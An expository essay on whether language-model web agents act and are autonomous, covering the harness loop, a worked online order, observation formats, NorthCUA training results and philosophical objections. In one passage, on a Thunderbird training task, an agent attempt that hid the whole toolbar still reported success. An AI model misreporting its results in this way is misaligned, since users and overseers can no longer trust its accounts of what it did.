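# Whether language models can act in the world through web interfaces, and what this implies about their autonomy

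## The question and the terms it turns on

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies now connect these programs to web browsers, online shops and payment systems, and sell the result as an "AI agent". Suppose someone asks one of these products for the cheapest pack of size 4 coffee filters that can arrive by Friday. The model writes some text, and somebody or something chooses a shop, fills in an address and spends money. The filters arrive on Thursday. People who agree on every technical detail of how that happened can still disagree about who or what bought the filters, and about whether "autonomous" is a fair word for what happened.

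People were asking how a language model could act in the world before there were products built to do so. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *how would a language model become goal directed*, a questioner granted that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had a goal in a technical sense, roughly to find the most highly predicted next word, but objected that this goal "doesn't imply doing anything in the world". A reply listed five ways to get goal-directed behaviour out of a language model, including training it further by reward and putting it inside an outer program that uses its predictions to select actions. The questioner accepted that a model could serve as an oracle for a company or a person who acts, but still did not see how the model itself could go from outputting text to "having behavior", a step the reply seemed to take for granted.

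This worry was still fairly theoretical in September 2023, when Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Tool Use* that a model could recommend pizza toppings and draft what to tell the restaurant, but that most AI tools "can't place the order, not even online". Some AI agents now can. In a UK trial, an agent paid for nine pizzas straight from a bank account, according to TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card*. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent buy things once the user has confirmed the seller, the items and the total, as the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported in *ШІ-агенти вирішуватимуть, що купувати* (2026). Some retailers accept these agents, but others, including Amazon, block them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

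### What a language model is

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. In the first and longest stage of training, developers feed the model a huge amount of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to each token that came next in the text.

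This training teaches a model about what people do from what they write. To predict how a record of an online purchase continues, the model has to learn things such as that a postcode goes with a street, that people pay after filling the basket, and that someone who wants size 4 filters won't choose size 2. But the training doesn't connect the model to a shop. A model with only this training can't open a page or check whether an order went through, and it computes nothing until someone gives it an input. Skill at prediction also doesn't amount to a purpose in the world, so the forum's questioner was right about GPT-3. Developers have since added training stages that reward a model for completing tasks. "It only predicts the next word" therefore describes the form of a current model's output better than it describes what the training selected for.

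"Text in, text out" is also only roughly true now. Current models can read images too, so software can show them a web page as a screenshot. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses such a model as its running example, one that navigates the buttons and menus that programs show to people. The model still outputs a string of tokens, but some of them name an action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result as new input. A language model together with a harness that lets it operate websites is a web agent.

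### Four questions that people run together

Can the system bring about an effect in the world, such as the delivery of a parcel of filters? If so, is this the system's own action, or does the system only help to cause the effect? If it is an action, is it autonomous? And is the system responsible for it, so that the system alone would be to blame if the wrong filters came?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. A cat that walks across a keyboard can cause an order to be placed, but it has not performed the act of ordering. A clerk who types exactly what her manager dictates is acting, but we would not call her autonomous in doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), a person can govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong, so it seems that an autonomous agent can do wrong without being to blame.

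A lack of autonomy may still imply a lack of responsibility. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä start from the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that a being's history bears on whether it is autonomous. They argue that, on this view, a robot could have every capacity that moral agency usually requires and still be neither autonomous nor responsible, because engineers made it what it is. If they are right, a web agent could pass any performance test and still not be responsible for its actions, because of how it was made.

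Writers on AI do not always distinguish agency from autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), explain agency in this context as the capacity to perform actions "without external direction or control", which most people would call autonomy. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses the two terms almost interchangeably, for the stated reason that autonomy is the only component of agency its experiments vary. This is harmless within one experiment, but it misleads readers who then take evidence that an agent ran unattended as evidence that it acts, or the reverse.

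Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between agency and autonomy with two software agents. One has only a calculator and works through sums all day in the background while nobody watches. It can do very little, so its agency is low, but its autonomy is high. The other has a browser and a dozen other tools but keeps stopping to ask its user what she would prefer, so it has more agency and less autonomy.

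### Agency, weak and strong

The weak sense of agency comes from computer science. Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through ..." and acting on it through actuators. A software agent senses keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by displaying something on a screen, writing a file or sending packets. The definition mentions no goal. Russell and Norvig describe an agent's behaviour as a function from everything it has perceived so far to its next action. A language model, which maps a sequence to a next token, has much the same form, as do many simple devices. They concede that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after someone keys in a sum, but say this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They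 offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems and deny that it divides the world into agents and non-agents.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), by contrast, wanted a dividing line. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, they complained that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, then every program is an agent. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is situated in an environment and is part of it, and that senses and acts on that environment over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, in ways that affect what it senses later. An ordinary payroll program doesn't qualify, because its output does not normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A thermostat does qualify, which Franklin and Graesser accept as a risk of having any definition.

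Franklin and Graesser's phrase "its own agenda" includes goals that somebody else designed in, as with all ordinary software agents, so a system need not have chosen its own goals to be an agent. They also hold that whether something is an agent depends on its environment. A robot with only visual sensors, for example, stops being an agent in the dark. By this standard, a language model without tools that answers one question and halts closely resembles the payroll program, but the same model connected to a browser may not. In what follows, agency in the weak sense means sensing an environment and affecting it in pursuit of a goal, whoever set the goal.

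The strong sense comes from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard version to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. A reason here is a goal paired with a view of how to reach it. Davidson took these to be a desire and a belief. For example, someone buys filters because she wants coffee tomorrow and thinks that buying filters is the way to get it. Things a person does by accident still count as her actions if she does them by doing something on purpose. Someone who turns on a light on purpose and so alerts a burglar has alerted him, even if she had no idea he was there. Likewise, someone who means to buy filters and picks the wrong ones has still bought the wrong ones. In the strong sense, a web agent has bought the wrong size only if it did something in the episode for a reason.

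Davidson added that the desire and the belief must cause the action, and in the right way. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The wish unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The climber gets what he wanted, but he has not acted. So a goal followed by a matching result is not enough for agency in the strong sense, and a record of successful purchases could not establish it alone.

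Whether an AI system acts for reasons depends on what it takes to have a belief or a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two views. Some philosophers follow Daniel Dennett in ascribing beliefs and desires wherever doing so predicts behaviour well, and on their view there is no obvious obstacle to ascribing them to software. Others require the right internal states, and it is far from obvious that software has them. The entry also describes a more basic kind of agency, which Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009, that needs no mental states and that even bacteria have. Machines do not qualify, because the proposal requires an agent to maintain itself through its own metabolism. The thermostat that passes Franklin and Graesser's test fails this one, because the two tests set different minimum requirements for agency.

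### Three senses of autonomy

In its broadest sense, autonomy means self-rule. Engineers and philosophers have developed quite different notions from that idea, and news about web agents mixes them.

Engineers mostly use "autonomy" to mean working without supervision. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* reports that, over two decades of research on how people interact with robots, precise accounts of autonomy have mostly used a single scale of how much humans are involved. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Autonomy is then a design decision and need not increase with the agent's abilities. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, adds that a machine is more autonomous the wider the range of conditions in which it can operate without real-time human input.

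In a more demanding sense, an autonomous system chooses its own goals. Totschnig, in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), calls the engineers' usage "oddly weak" because it assumes that the machine's goal is already fixed. He contrasts it with Kant's idea of giving oneself the law, which he takes to mean deciding for oneself what one's goal or principle of action will be. Some technical writers also recognize this sense. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) uses a three-level scale whose top level includes systems that develop their own objectives.

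Autonomy can also mean governing oneself by reasons one endorses, which is the usual subject of philosophical work on personal autonomy. On Harry Frankfurt's account, people govern themselves when they act on desires that they want to be moved by. On Gary Watson's, they do so when they act on their judgment of what is worth doing. An addict who would rather resist the drug fails this test, but one who has no objection to the addiction passes it, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Some of them also require that people be able to question their own attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that someone whose upbringing removed that ability would be governed by her "programmers", a word that the entry uses about people but that applies almost literally to a trained model.

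Three cases help distinguish these notions: a thermostat, a courier delivering a parcel for a client, and a trader who buys and sells on her own account.

| | Works without supervision | Chooses its or her own goals | Governs itself or herself by endorsed reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, for months | No; the householder sets the temperature | No; it has no attitude to the setting |
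| Courier | Largely; she picks the route and nobody watches | Not on this job; the client fixes the address | Yes, if she stands behind her reasons for doing the work |
| Trader | Yes | Yes, including whether to trade at all | Usually, but not if she trades from a compulsion that she repudiates |

A thermostat can run for six hours without help, so autonomy in the engineers' sense implies little by itself. A web agent that shops for six hours copes with far more varied conditions, so on Formosa's account it has much more autonomy of this kind, but that does not give it the ability to choose a goal. The courier is the closest human parallel to the coffee filters example. She is an agent in both of the everyday meanings that Franklin and Graesser distinguish, since she acts, and she does so in place of someone else with that person's permission. The person or organisation she acts for is her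 principal. Having a principal means only that someone else set the goal of this trip, and she can still act and govern herself.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines autonomy by whether anyone retains authority over an agent's pursuit of its goals, regardless of where those goals came from. If an owner gives an agent its goals and can still revoke them, the agent is a delegate, however long it works alone. If the owner keeps no such authority, the agent is autonomous, even though it didn't choose its goals. By that test, the courier is a delegate because her client can call off the delivery, while a trader who runs her late father's shop exactly as he wished is autonomous because he can no longer revoke his instructions. Unlike the other senses of autonomy, this one reflects the importance of being able to stop an agent, even if nobody does. It is odder as an account of self-rule,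 since a machine that its owner set running and then abandoned would qualify.

Whether autonomous agents have arrived therefore depends on which sense of "autonomous" is meant. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, states that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation. One scale it reproduces defines full autonomy as performing all tasks without oversight or control, which combines ability with lack of supervision. An agent that buys coffee filters unattended falls far short of that definition but is still autonomous in the sense that Feng and colleagues use.

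### The three views

On one view, the language model only writes, and others do the acting: the harness that carries out the clicks, the people who built and deployed the system, and the user who asked for the filters. On another, a model acts if its outputs change what it receives next and it uses what it receives to pursue a goal. On a third, the agent does act, and the main question is its autonomy, which is a matter of degree that developers and users grant and can take back.

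## How a model that writes text places an order

People who hold any of the three views can agree about the mechanics. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), the harness carries out actions and returns the results, and it also builds the prompts, processes the model's answers and keeps track of the task. It repeats this cycle without a person stepping in between rounds.

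### The loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a developer guide to having the company's Claude models operate a computer, describes a repeated exchange between the model and the developer's program. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions, such as clicking, typing and taking a screenshot. The model replies with ordinary text, a request for one or more actions in a fixed format, or both. A request to click, for example, contains the name `left_click` and the coordinates `[512, 742]`. The program reads this, clicks at that point on a virtual screen, and sends back a short acknowledgement or a new screenshot. The model then runs again, and the exchange continues until the model replies without requesting an action or the program reaches its limit on the number of rounds (ten by default in the sample code).

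Anthropic says plainly that Claude "doesn't directly connect to this environment". If the developer's program ignores a requested click, no click happens.

The model also keeps no memory of the task between rounds. At each round, the harness has to supply any information the model needs from earlier ones, and the history of a long task outgrows the space available. One harness described below allows 26,000 tokens of input and replaces the oldest rounds with a short summary of facts when the history exceeds that limit. If the summary left out the Friday deadline, the model would continue shopping without taking it into account.

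### The loop in symbols

Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, write the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that sees only part of its situation. With the history abbreviated to a single letter, it comes to three lines:

aₜ ~ π( · | I, hₜ, oₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ)

oₜ₊₁ = Ω(sₜ₊₁)

The subscript t numbers the steps from 0. I is the instruction, which contains the user's request. The observation oₜ is what the harness shows the model at step t, and the history hₜ is all earlier observations and actions. The policy π assigns a probability to every possible action given I, hₜ and oₜ, and ~ means that the action aₜ is drawn from those probabilities. The state sₜ is the full condition of the browser and the website, including what the model can't see, such as the shop's stock records. P gives the new state that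 results from an action, and Ω gives the part of that state the model sees.

Only the first line involves the language model. An action is a string of tokens w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, so if c stands for I, hₜ and oₜ together, its probability is a product of ordinary next-token probabilities:

π(aₜ | c) = p(w₁ | c) × p(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The model does the same computation when it chooses an action as when it continues a story. Unlike most stories, though, an action can change what the model reads next.

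The second line simplifies by making the next state depend only on the present state and the agent's action. On a live site, another customer can take the last pack between two clicks. Enomoto and colleagues' full statement also has a reward function, R, which scores the outcome. Researchers use such a score to test or train an agent, but an agent can buy coffee filters without it.

### One order from start to finish

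The following example uses an invented shop. The page layout and commands follow a text-based harness from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which ran on the researchers' own copies of Amazon, Gmail and five other kinds of site. The user has already signed in, and the shop has her address and card on file.

1. The user asks for the cheapest pack of size 4 coffee filters that can arrive by Friday. The harness opens the shop's home page and combines her request, the list of permitted commands and a text version of the page into one input.
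2. The page has a search box, which the harness has labelled a12. The model writes `fill('a12', 'size 4 coffee filters')`.
3. The harness splits this string into a command, an element and some text. It checks that the page has an element a12, has the browser enter the text, and sends the model the updated page.
4. The model writes `press('a12', 'Enter')`. The browser asks the shop's server for matching products, and the server returns a page of results.
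5. The harness converts the results into text. The model receives this:

```
goal: Buy the cheapest pack of size 4 coffee filters that can arrive by Friday.
last_action: press('a12', 'Enter')
last_action_error:
url: https://shop.example/search?q=size+4+coffee+filters
RootWebArea "Search results"
  [b3] link "Cart (0)"
  [b20] list
    [b21] listitem
      [b22] link "Paper filters, size 2, pack of 100"
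      [b23] StaticText "$2.99, arrives Thursday"
      [b25] button "Add to cart" clickable
    [b31] listitem
      [b32] link "Paper filters, size 4, pack of 80"
      [b33] StaticText "$3.49, arrives Monday"
      [b35] button "Add to cart" clickable
    [b41] listitem
      [b42] link "Paper filters, size 4, pack of 100"
      [b43] StaticText "$4.29, arrives Thursday"
      [b45] button "Add to cart" clickable
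```

6. The cheapest pack is the wrong size and the next cheapest would come too late. The model writes `click('b45')`.
7. The harness looks up b45 and has the browser click it. Code in the page tells the server to add the pack to the cart, and the next observation contains "Cart (1)".
8. The model writes `click('b3')` to open the cart and, once it has received that page, `click('c18')` to go to the checkout.
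9. The checkout page lists her address, delivery on Thursday and a total of $4.29, above a button labelled "Place order". The model writes `click('d40')`. This harness holds back any click on such a button until the user agrees, so it shows her the total, and she agrees.
10. The harness has the browser click the button. Code in the page gathers the details, and the browser sends the order to the shop.
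11. The server records the order and returns a confirmation page. The model writes `send_msg_to_user('Ordered 100 size 4 filters for $4.29, arriving Thursday.')`. The harness treats this command as the end of the task, passes the message on and stops.

The model wrote seven short commands. The pause in step 9 is part of this harness, and a developer could leave it out. When a model returns several actions at once, Anthropic advises developers who want a person's approval to check for it before each action, because one reply may contain every step of a consequential task.

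### What the shop receives

Apart from some routine lines, the message that the browser sends in step 10 might read:

```
POST /api/orders HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Content-Type: application/json
Cookie: session=7f3a91c2

{"cart": "c-1182", "address": "home", "delivery": "Thursday", "card": "card-1"}
```

This message is also text. The word POST marks it as a submission, whereas a request to view a page normally begins with GET. The cookie is a code that links the message to the user's signed-in session. Newer versions of the web's protocol pack the same fields into a compact binary form, and browsers encrypt them before sending them, but the shop's software recovers the same contents.

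The model wrote `click('d40')`, a command that appears nowhere in this request. The page's code and the browser composed the request, as they would have if the user had clicked the button herself. A programmer with the session code could also type the request by hand, and the filters would still arrive. On the test sites of Yin and colleagues, for example, the page and the agent use the same public addresses on the server, and the researchers added nothing to the pages to help agents.

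Placing an order online means getting the right text to a server. The order is the same kind of message whether a person or a model set it off, although shops may be able to tell them apart by other evidence, such as the timing of clicks or the type of browser. So the fact that a model produces only text doesn't rule out its placing orders. Someone who denies that it places them needs another reason, for instance that other software sent the text or that the model meant nothing by it.

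### Ways of showing a page

The harness in the illustration gave the model an accessibility tree. Browsers and operating systems produce these trees for assistive technology such as screen readers. Each entry describes one item on the page, with a role such as "button" and a name such as "Add to cart". *Region4Web* (2026) explains that, to prepare a tree for a model, a program usually takes it from the browser, drops entries that have no accessible content, and writes each remaining entry as an indented line with an identifier. This method also removes wrapper elements that only group other items, so a product, its price and its button may end up in one long flat list that no longer shows they belong together. *Region4Web* keeps such a wrapper when at least two of its branches contain something visible.

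A harness can instead pass on the page's HTML code, which is much more detailed but very long. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field for a parcel's weight took over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the accessibility tree. According to the same paper, many commercial sites have incomplete trees because their developers did not do the extra work that accessibility requires. Neither the model nor a blind customer can use the tree to tell what an unnamed button does.

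The third option is a screenshot. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows an early Wikipedia home page in all three forms side by side, and only the screenshot looks like what a visitor would see. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents on desktops, phones and websites, uses screenshots alone in its main results because they are available everywhere and don't depend on each program providing a proper description of itself.

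Enomoto and colleagues measured how much the choice matters. They gave agents 330 workplace tasks, such as filling in forms and ordering items, on a business software platform, with at most 15 steps per task. Some of their results, as percentages of tasks completed:

| | Accessibility tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average input per step (GPT-5.1) | 6,720 tokens | 56,653 tokens | 7,446 tokens |
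| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8 | 73.3 | 59.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 | 53.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4 | 27.6 | cannot take images |

HTML required more than eight times as much input, and whether it was worthwhile depended on the model. Enomoto and colleagues examined the failed actions and found that gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, named nonexistent elements more often when it read HTML. With HTML, the stronger models less often clicked on something covering the intended button, perhaps because this HTML included which elements lay on top of others. Most of their gains came from sorting and filtering lists and from reading charts. HTML made almost no difference to how well GPT-5.1 at high effort or Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordered from a catalogue, the task closest to the coffee filters case.

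In Yin and colleagues' tests on unmodified sites, agents that had only screenshots had task completion rates 21 to 51 percentage points lower than text-based agents built on the same models. When the researchers introduced faults into the sites, 57% of the screenshot agents' classified failures were failures to operate the page, mostly from repeating one action without progress, against 7% for the text-based agents. These results don't isolate the effect of using pictures instead of text, because the text-based harness also gave the model its last action, any error message and the page's address, while the screenshot harness gave it none of these. Without this information, a model may be more likely to repeat an action that failed.

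### Ways of acting

An agent that works from screenshots usually acts through a mouse and keyboard. To click, its model has to give the coordinates of a point on the image, and an error of a few pixels can put the click on the wrong control. If the harness shrinks a screenshot before sending it to the model, it also has to scale the coordinates back up, or the click will land in the wrong place.

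Element commands such as `click('b45')` avoid the aiming problem. Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers, gives each item in its text snapshot a reference and clicks whichever item the caller names. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* likewise returns a page as text with a reference for each link, text box and button. Such a command can still fail if the model invents a reference, or if the page has changed since the harness last read it. It also can't act on anything that appears in the picture but not in the tree.

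Both methods are slow, because the model usually has to run again after each action or two. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open models that the Shanghai company Qiji Zhifeng trained to use computers. The smallest model, running on a single graphics processor, took an average of 617 seconds per task on a set of 320 web tasks that it could complete. The developers then added a component that could choose an operation and a page element without generating the command token by token. The faster of two versions cut the average to 267 seconds, but success on the full set of 812 tasks fell from 64.2% to 60.6%.

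The phrase "text in, text out" does not fully describe that faster version. For 31% of its actions, the model scored the available options instead of writing a command, and software turned the highest-scoring option into a click. Someone watching the browser could not have distinguished these clicks from the ones that began as text.

Letting the model request several actions in one reply also saves time. Anthropic says to run the actions in order, stop at the first failure and tell the model which ones did not run. The model can then plan again, but it could not look at the page between actions.

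With a programming interface, the agent doesn't need to use the web page. The shop could publish a command such as `create_order`, and the model would fill in the product, address and delivery day. One call could then replace most of the eleven steps above, and the model wouldn't have to find buttons or deal with pop-ups. Its output would be nearly the same as the message the shop receives. But somebody has to build the interface and let agents use it. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* justifies work on graphical interfaces on the grounds that programs offer many functions to people that they don't offer to other programs.

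### How models learn to do this

A model trained only to continue web text may know what a checkout page is for without knowing where to click. NorthCUA's developers started from Qwen3.5, a family of models that can read images, and trained models of three sizes in three stages.

In the first stage, the models learned from recorded tasks and from about 40,000 separate exercises in finding controls. Each exercise consisted of a screenshot, a description of one control and its location. The developers used software to detect buttons and icons, then had a language model describe each one in several ways. In a calendar, for example, "Select the Week tab" and "Select week view" refer to the same location. For obscure icons, a program first looked up the manual. Coordinates ran from 0 to 1,000 in each direction on any screen, so the centre was always (500, 500).

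After training, the largest model found 92% of the targets less than 16 pixels across in a test using professional software, and the smallest found 53%. In another test, the largest model found 92% of the controls that were on the screen. When the requested control was missing, it correctly declined to point at anything only 76% of the time. The rest of the time it gave a location, which in a real task could have led it to click the wrong thing.

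This stage used over 100,000 recorded tasks, with more than four million individual steps. The demonstrations came largely from AI agents rather than people. These agents attempted the tasks, and another AI agent inspected the results and kept the successful attempts. Training on these records is next-token prediction again. The model is given the request, the page and the history, and learns to assign a higher probability to the recorded response. In the second stage, the developers repeated this with about 3,000 long tasks, averaging around 100 steps, whose final results had passed an automatic check.

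Imitation has a weakness. A model working alone makes mistakes that the records don't contain, and then finds itself on pages that no demonstration covered. The third stage, reinforcement learning, lets it practise on its own attempts. The developers prepared about 1,500 desktop tasks and 500 web tasks. For each task the model made several attempts from the same starting point, and a program checked the final state and gave each attempt a reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. The method, group relative policy optimisation, then compares the attempts with one another. In its usual form, attempt i gets the score

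Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / d

where rᵢ is its reward, m is the average reward in the group and d is the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes the tokens from attempts with a positive score more probable and those from attempts with a negative score less probable. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the rewards don't differ and the group teaches nothing, so the developers chose tasks on which trial runs had given mixed results.

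In one group of eight attempts, the task was to hide a single button in the email program Thunderbird and make another change to its settings. Two of the attempts began with the same five actions, but one then hid the whole toolbar, while the other hid only the button. Both reported success, but the training signal depended only on the saved settings. The checking program read these and gave the first attempt 0 and the second 1. Five of the eight attempts succeeded, so m was 0.625, and before division by d a success scored +0.375 and a failure −0.625.

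On the 812 web tasks, the smallest model completed 54.9% after the first stage, 64.2% after the second and 67.2% after the third. The largest completed 69.1%, 69.6% and 73.9%, so it gained little from the long demonstrations in the second stage and more from practice in the third. These figures do not show how much of the last gain came from reinforcement learning rather than from extra training of any kind, because the developers report no version given the same extra training on more demonstrations.

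### From World of Bits to current products

Training programs to use websites is older than the language models that now do it. In *World of Bits* (2017), Tianlin Shi, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues trained neural networks to operate small web pages with a mouse and keyboard. They used demonstrations and reinforcement learning, as NorthCUA's developers did nine years later, but the 2017 networks had not learned from large amounts of text.

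OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) connected GPT-3 to a text-only browser to research answers to questions. It could search, follow links, scroll and quote, but it had no command for filling in a form. The next year Shunyu Yao and colleagues built WebShop, a simulated store with over a million real product listings where an agent had to find and buy an item that matched a written request. The purchase ended the exercise, and nothing was shipped. Yao then published ReAct with another group. In this method, a model alternates between written reasoning and actions, and reads the result of each action before continuing. Enomoto and colleagues and the NorthCUA developers both cite ReAct for the loop they use. Also in 2022, the start-up Adept demonstrated ACT-1, a model that worked in ordinary web applications through a browser extension.

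AutoGPT, an open-source program from the spring of 2023, made the loop famous. It had GPT-4 break a user's goal into smaller tasks and work through them, with the model's earlier output included in its next input. AutoGPT needed no new model, which shows that much of the change from chatbot to agent can come from the harness.

Anthropic released its first version of computer use in October 2024. The programmer Simon Willison said its most important new ability was giving the coordinates of a point in a screenshot. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do this, so they could not reliably indicate where to click. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which worked from screenshots and could prompt the user to confirm an order before submitting it.

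The products have changed quickly since then. OpenAI built Operator's main functions into ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, according to the release notes for *ChatGPT agent* (2025), and retired Operator the following month. In October 2025 it launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, but later scheduled it to stop working on 9 August 2026, as TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026) reports. ChatGPT agent is gone too, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs people to ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks introduced in July 2026, and to a browser that runs on OpenAI's own computers. Anthropic has put a browser into Cowork, part of its desktop app, where Claude can fill in forms and, according to Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, work through sites that have no connector, or ready-made link to Claude.

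## The view that the model only writes and others act

An order is only text, so people who hold that the model merely writes need a further reason. Some say that a language model does nothing by itself, and that the system around it or the person using that system is what acts. Others say that the model doesn't mean what it writes, so its command to click "Place order" is not a decision to buy. A third group, mostly philosophers of biology and mind, says that an agent must keep itself in existence and be capable of failing to do so. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two.

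### The model and the system around it

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, separates the "bare-bones" model from the systems that people build on it. On his account, a user who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and gets back "Neil Armstrong" has really asked which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of a large body of human writing. He argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, a person can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" isn't a statement that anyone could know to be true.

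In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) asks which words suit which systems. He denies having meant, as some readers thought, that language models are "just" next-token predictors and so can't have beliefs. A bare model, he writes, "doesn't do anything until it is embedded in a larger system". A chat program does something, but it can't check whether a particular pot is full of water, and Shanahan thinks the word "belief" applies primarily where such checks are possible. As developers add image input, then actions such as retrieving web pages, then a robot body or an avatar, talk of belief needs fewer and fewer caveats.

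A web agent can check whether the shop has size 4 filters, so it is some way up this scale. Shanahan doesn't say where on the scale the caveats stop applying. But his argument shifts agency from the model to the system and doesn't eliminate it. Similarly, the fact that a brain can't buy anything on its own doesn't mean that people don't shop. It can be true both that the model only writes and that the web agent, which consists of the model and its harness, buys the filters.

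Which part of the system determines the outcome also matters. In the example order, the harness carried out the click, but the model's output determined which pack went into the cart. The harness would have clicked the button for the wrong size if the output had specified it.

Shanahan considered further training but thought it changed little. After training on human ratings, he says, the user is asking which likely words raters would most approve of. That was a fair description of chatbots in 2022, but it is a less good description of the reinforcement learning that NorthCUA's developers used, which rewarded attempts for their results. That training selects for text that has a certain effect, whether or not any person would approve of the wording.

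Others attribute all the agency to the people involved. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) call language models tools and say that a model is no more a collaborator than clay is to a sculptor. On their view, all the values in the exchange belong to the user and to the people and companies behind the system. This view has some merit. The user wanted the filters, set the deadline and agreed to the total, so it is natural to say that she bought them. But that doesn't show that the model did not act too. When a customer sends an assistant to the shop for filters, the customer has bought them, and the assistant has still acted.

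### Whether there is one system to do the acting

If the system acts, there has to be a system that one can pick out and follow. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that there reliably is. They list four conditions that anything must meet before it can count as an agent:

- Identifiability: an observer can tell it apart from its surroundings and from other agents.
- Continuity: it remains the same agent during a session.
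- Persistence: it remains the same agent from one session to another.
- Consistency: its descriptions, aims and actions don't contradict one another.

They then name four features of language models that make these conditions harder to meet. A model stores nothing from one call to the next, and its output is partly random. Small changes in the wording of its input can change the output a lot. It also receives everything as tokens, so it deals only with descriptions of things.

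Developers try to fix this with memory files, tools and planning modules. Perrier and Bennett reply that a memory file only adds text to the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Two agents can also share one model and part of one memory, which makes it unclear whether they are two agents or two views of the same one. Tool calls at least leave a log that an observer can trace, but rewording a page may still lead the model to make a different call.

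One objection is that people and companies also change, yet we still accept that they act. Perrier and Bennett answer that a person persists no matter how others describe her, that reliable legal practices hold a company together, and that code does the same for an ordinary program. They say an agent whose character depends on the wording of its prompt has nothing comparable.

The answer about companies considerably weakens the objection. If stable practices can make one agent out of a changing set of employees, they might do the same for a changing set of model calls. A user account, a signed-in session, a fixed model version and a log of every click would be a start, and they are probably enough for an eleven-step order. The objection is more serious for an agent that is supposed to keep its commitments over months. Perrier and Bennett treat the size of the problem as largely an empirical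 question, and want developers to measure how stable an agent's identity is before, during and after deployment. That fits their stated conclusion that these are not *normal* agents, which doesn't show that they are not agents at all.

### Writing "buy" without meaning it

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller set out the argument from meaning in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between that form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. They argued that a system that learns from form alone has no way to learn meaning.

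"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates its argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts in and impersonates one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it doesn't know what to tell her.

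Shanahan illustrates the point about intent with Bob, who tells Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Bob knows that a person asked and that his answer will affect what she believes. A simple question-answering program has no such knowledge. A sceptic can similarly say that the model wrote `click('d40')` because such text tends to follow such pages, and that it had no intention of getting anybody any filters. On Davidson's account, an action requires a desire and a belief that cause it, and the sceptic says the model had neither.

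Keshet (2026) restates this view in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. He holds that a model's outputs have only derived intentionality, meaning that they are about things only in the borrowed way a printed sentence is. He also argues that the model doesn't own its outputs as commitments, that reasons don't guide them, and that the randomness in picking tokens doesn't amount to choice. He is right about the randomness, but an agent can work without it. A developer can have the software take the most probable token every time, and the agent could still order the right filters. If any part of the process counts as choice, it is how the model arrives at the probabilities. Keshet is also concerned with the kind of agency that moral responsibility requires, and ordering filters may require much less.

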